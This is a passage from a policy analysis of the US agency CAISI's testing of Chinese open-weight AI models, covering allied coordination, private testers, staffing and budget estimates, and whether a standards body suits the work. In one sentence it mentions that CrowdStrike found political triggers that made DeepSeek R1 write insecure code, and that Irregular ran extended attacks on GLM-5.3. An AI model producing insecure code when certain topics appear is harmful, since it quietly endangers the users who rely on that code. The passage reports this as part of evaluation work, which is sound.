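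The proposed group would also plan joint action against Chinese developers, which allies may not want. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advised Britain not to follow if the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese AI. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would most harm British start-ups that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. Allies could agree on a common test without agreeing on what to do about the results, so keeping the two tasks separate would make a common test easier to achieve.

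Private testers are often the quickest, as Artificial Analysis was with GLM-5.3. They also run specialised tests. Irregular ran longer attacks on GLM-5.3 than CAISI is known to have run, and CrowdStrike looked for political triggers that made R1 write insecure code. But private companies choose which models to test and can stop at any time. Some also have products to sell or, like Anthropic, compete with the companies they test. Officials can use their findings but can't order them to test a particular model, which is a good reason for the government to keep its own testers.

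### Staff and money

No reliable current figure for CAISI's staff is available. CAISI's share of Congress's funding for NIST in the 2026 financial year was $10 million, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). IFP estimated CAISI's total budget at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

| Amount per year | What it would pay for | Source |
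|---|---|---|
| $10–20 million | CAISI's work on Chinese models | *Red Lines* |
| $26 million | A limited CAISI with basic tests of American and foreign models | IFP |
| $28 million | The whole of CAISI, as requested for 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| $60 million | An adequate operation for testing Chinese models | Remler, August 2026 |
| $84 million | All of CAISI's tasks related to preparing for advanced AI | IFP |

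Under IFP's cost assumptions, a budget of $15 million would pay for roughly 33 people and one of $28 million for roughly 62. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each employee, adds 10% for overheads, and then adds 18% of that total for contracts and computing. Evaluating seven Chinese developers' major releases within days, while also testing American models and writing standards, would be a lot of work for 33 people.

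Estimates of the funding needed for Chinese models alone have risen quickly. Remler asked for $10–20 million in June and $60 million in August, after Kimi K3 came out. The larger figure may cover a broader operation, but the increase also shows how uncertain such estimates are.

The White House wants to more than double CAISI's budget in 2027, from $11 million by NIST's count. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. But the same request would cut total funding for the laboratories at NIST, which houses CAISI, by 14%, from $844 million to $729 million. In June the House's version gave the laboratories slightly less than that.

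### Whether a standards body should do this work

Remler and IFP both argue that CAISI is the right office to evaluate Chinese models. Remler points out that this is already part of its official mandate, though it has done so only occasionally. IFP adds that companies hold most knowledge about frontier AI and keep it secret from competitors, and that few people in government can interpret what does become public. CNAS (2025) made a similar point and noted that the companies lack expertise in national security. CAISI works with both the companies and others in government.

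The House select committee on the CCP has also urged the Commerce Department to expand CAISI's role, according to *Red Lines*. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill from June 2026, has a section on CAISI (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Legislation could give CAISI a firmer basis than the AI Action Plan, which IFP notes recommends actions without legally requiring them.

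Another argument in CAISI's favour is that anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat a published test, whereas a spy agency usually has to hide how it knows something. A measurement institute is well suited to producing results that others can repeat, and companies and allies can use them without seeing any secrets.

The case against has fewer open supporters, and no prominent critic is known to have called for CAISI to stop testing Chinese models. Eric Hartford came closest by describing the DeepSeek report as industrial policy presented as security research. Chatham House, writing about Britain, argued that technical credibility, not competition, would make it possible to govern frontier AI, and praised UK AISI for having that credibility. The same reasoning suggests that CAISI loses some credibility each time a cabinet secretary uses its results to declare that America is winning.

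Remler proposes applying the same standards to American and Chinese models. This would help, but Remler also wants the United States to act directly to weaken China's AI developers. A Chinese company or a neutral government has little reason to trust a test whose leading supporter sees it as part of that effort. Publishing the methods and sample questions would do more to win trust, because critics could then check the results.

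Joint work with UK AISI may also help, since it is harder for one government to shape a report that another has to sign. The arrangement is less attractive for UK AISI, because within days of the Kimi K3 assessment, American officials were using its results in a domestic argument about regulation.

Because CAISI's budget is small, work on Chinese models could also crowd out testing of American ones, which are more capable and which far more Americans use. *Red Lines* makes the opposite complaint, that Western researchers and regulators have concentrated almost entirely on American developers and given China's "a free pass". There is some support for this, since CAISI published nothing on a Chinese model for eight months after testing R1.

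The two kinds of work overlap considerably. CAISI can't measure how far behind a Chinese model is without testing American models too, and IFP expects a well-made set of tests to last for years without major changes. The two compete mainly for specialists' time in the weeks after a big release. When American and Chinese companies launch powerful models within the same two weeks, as they did in July 2026, an office of a few dozen people has to choose which to examine first.
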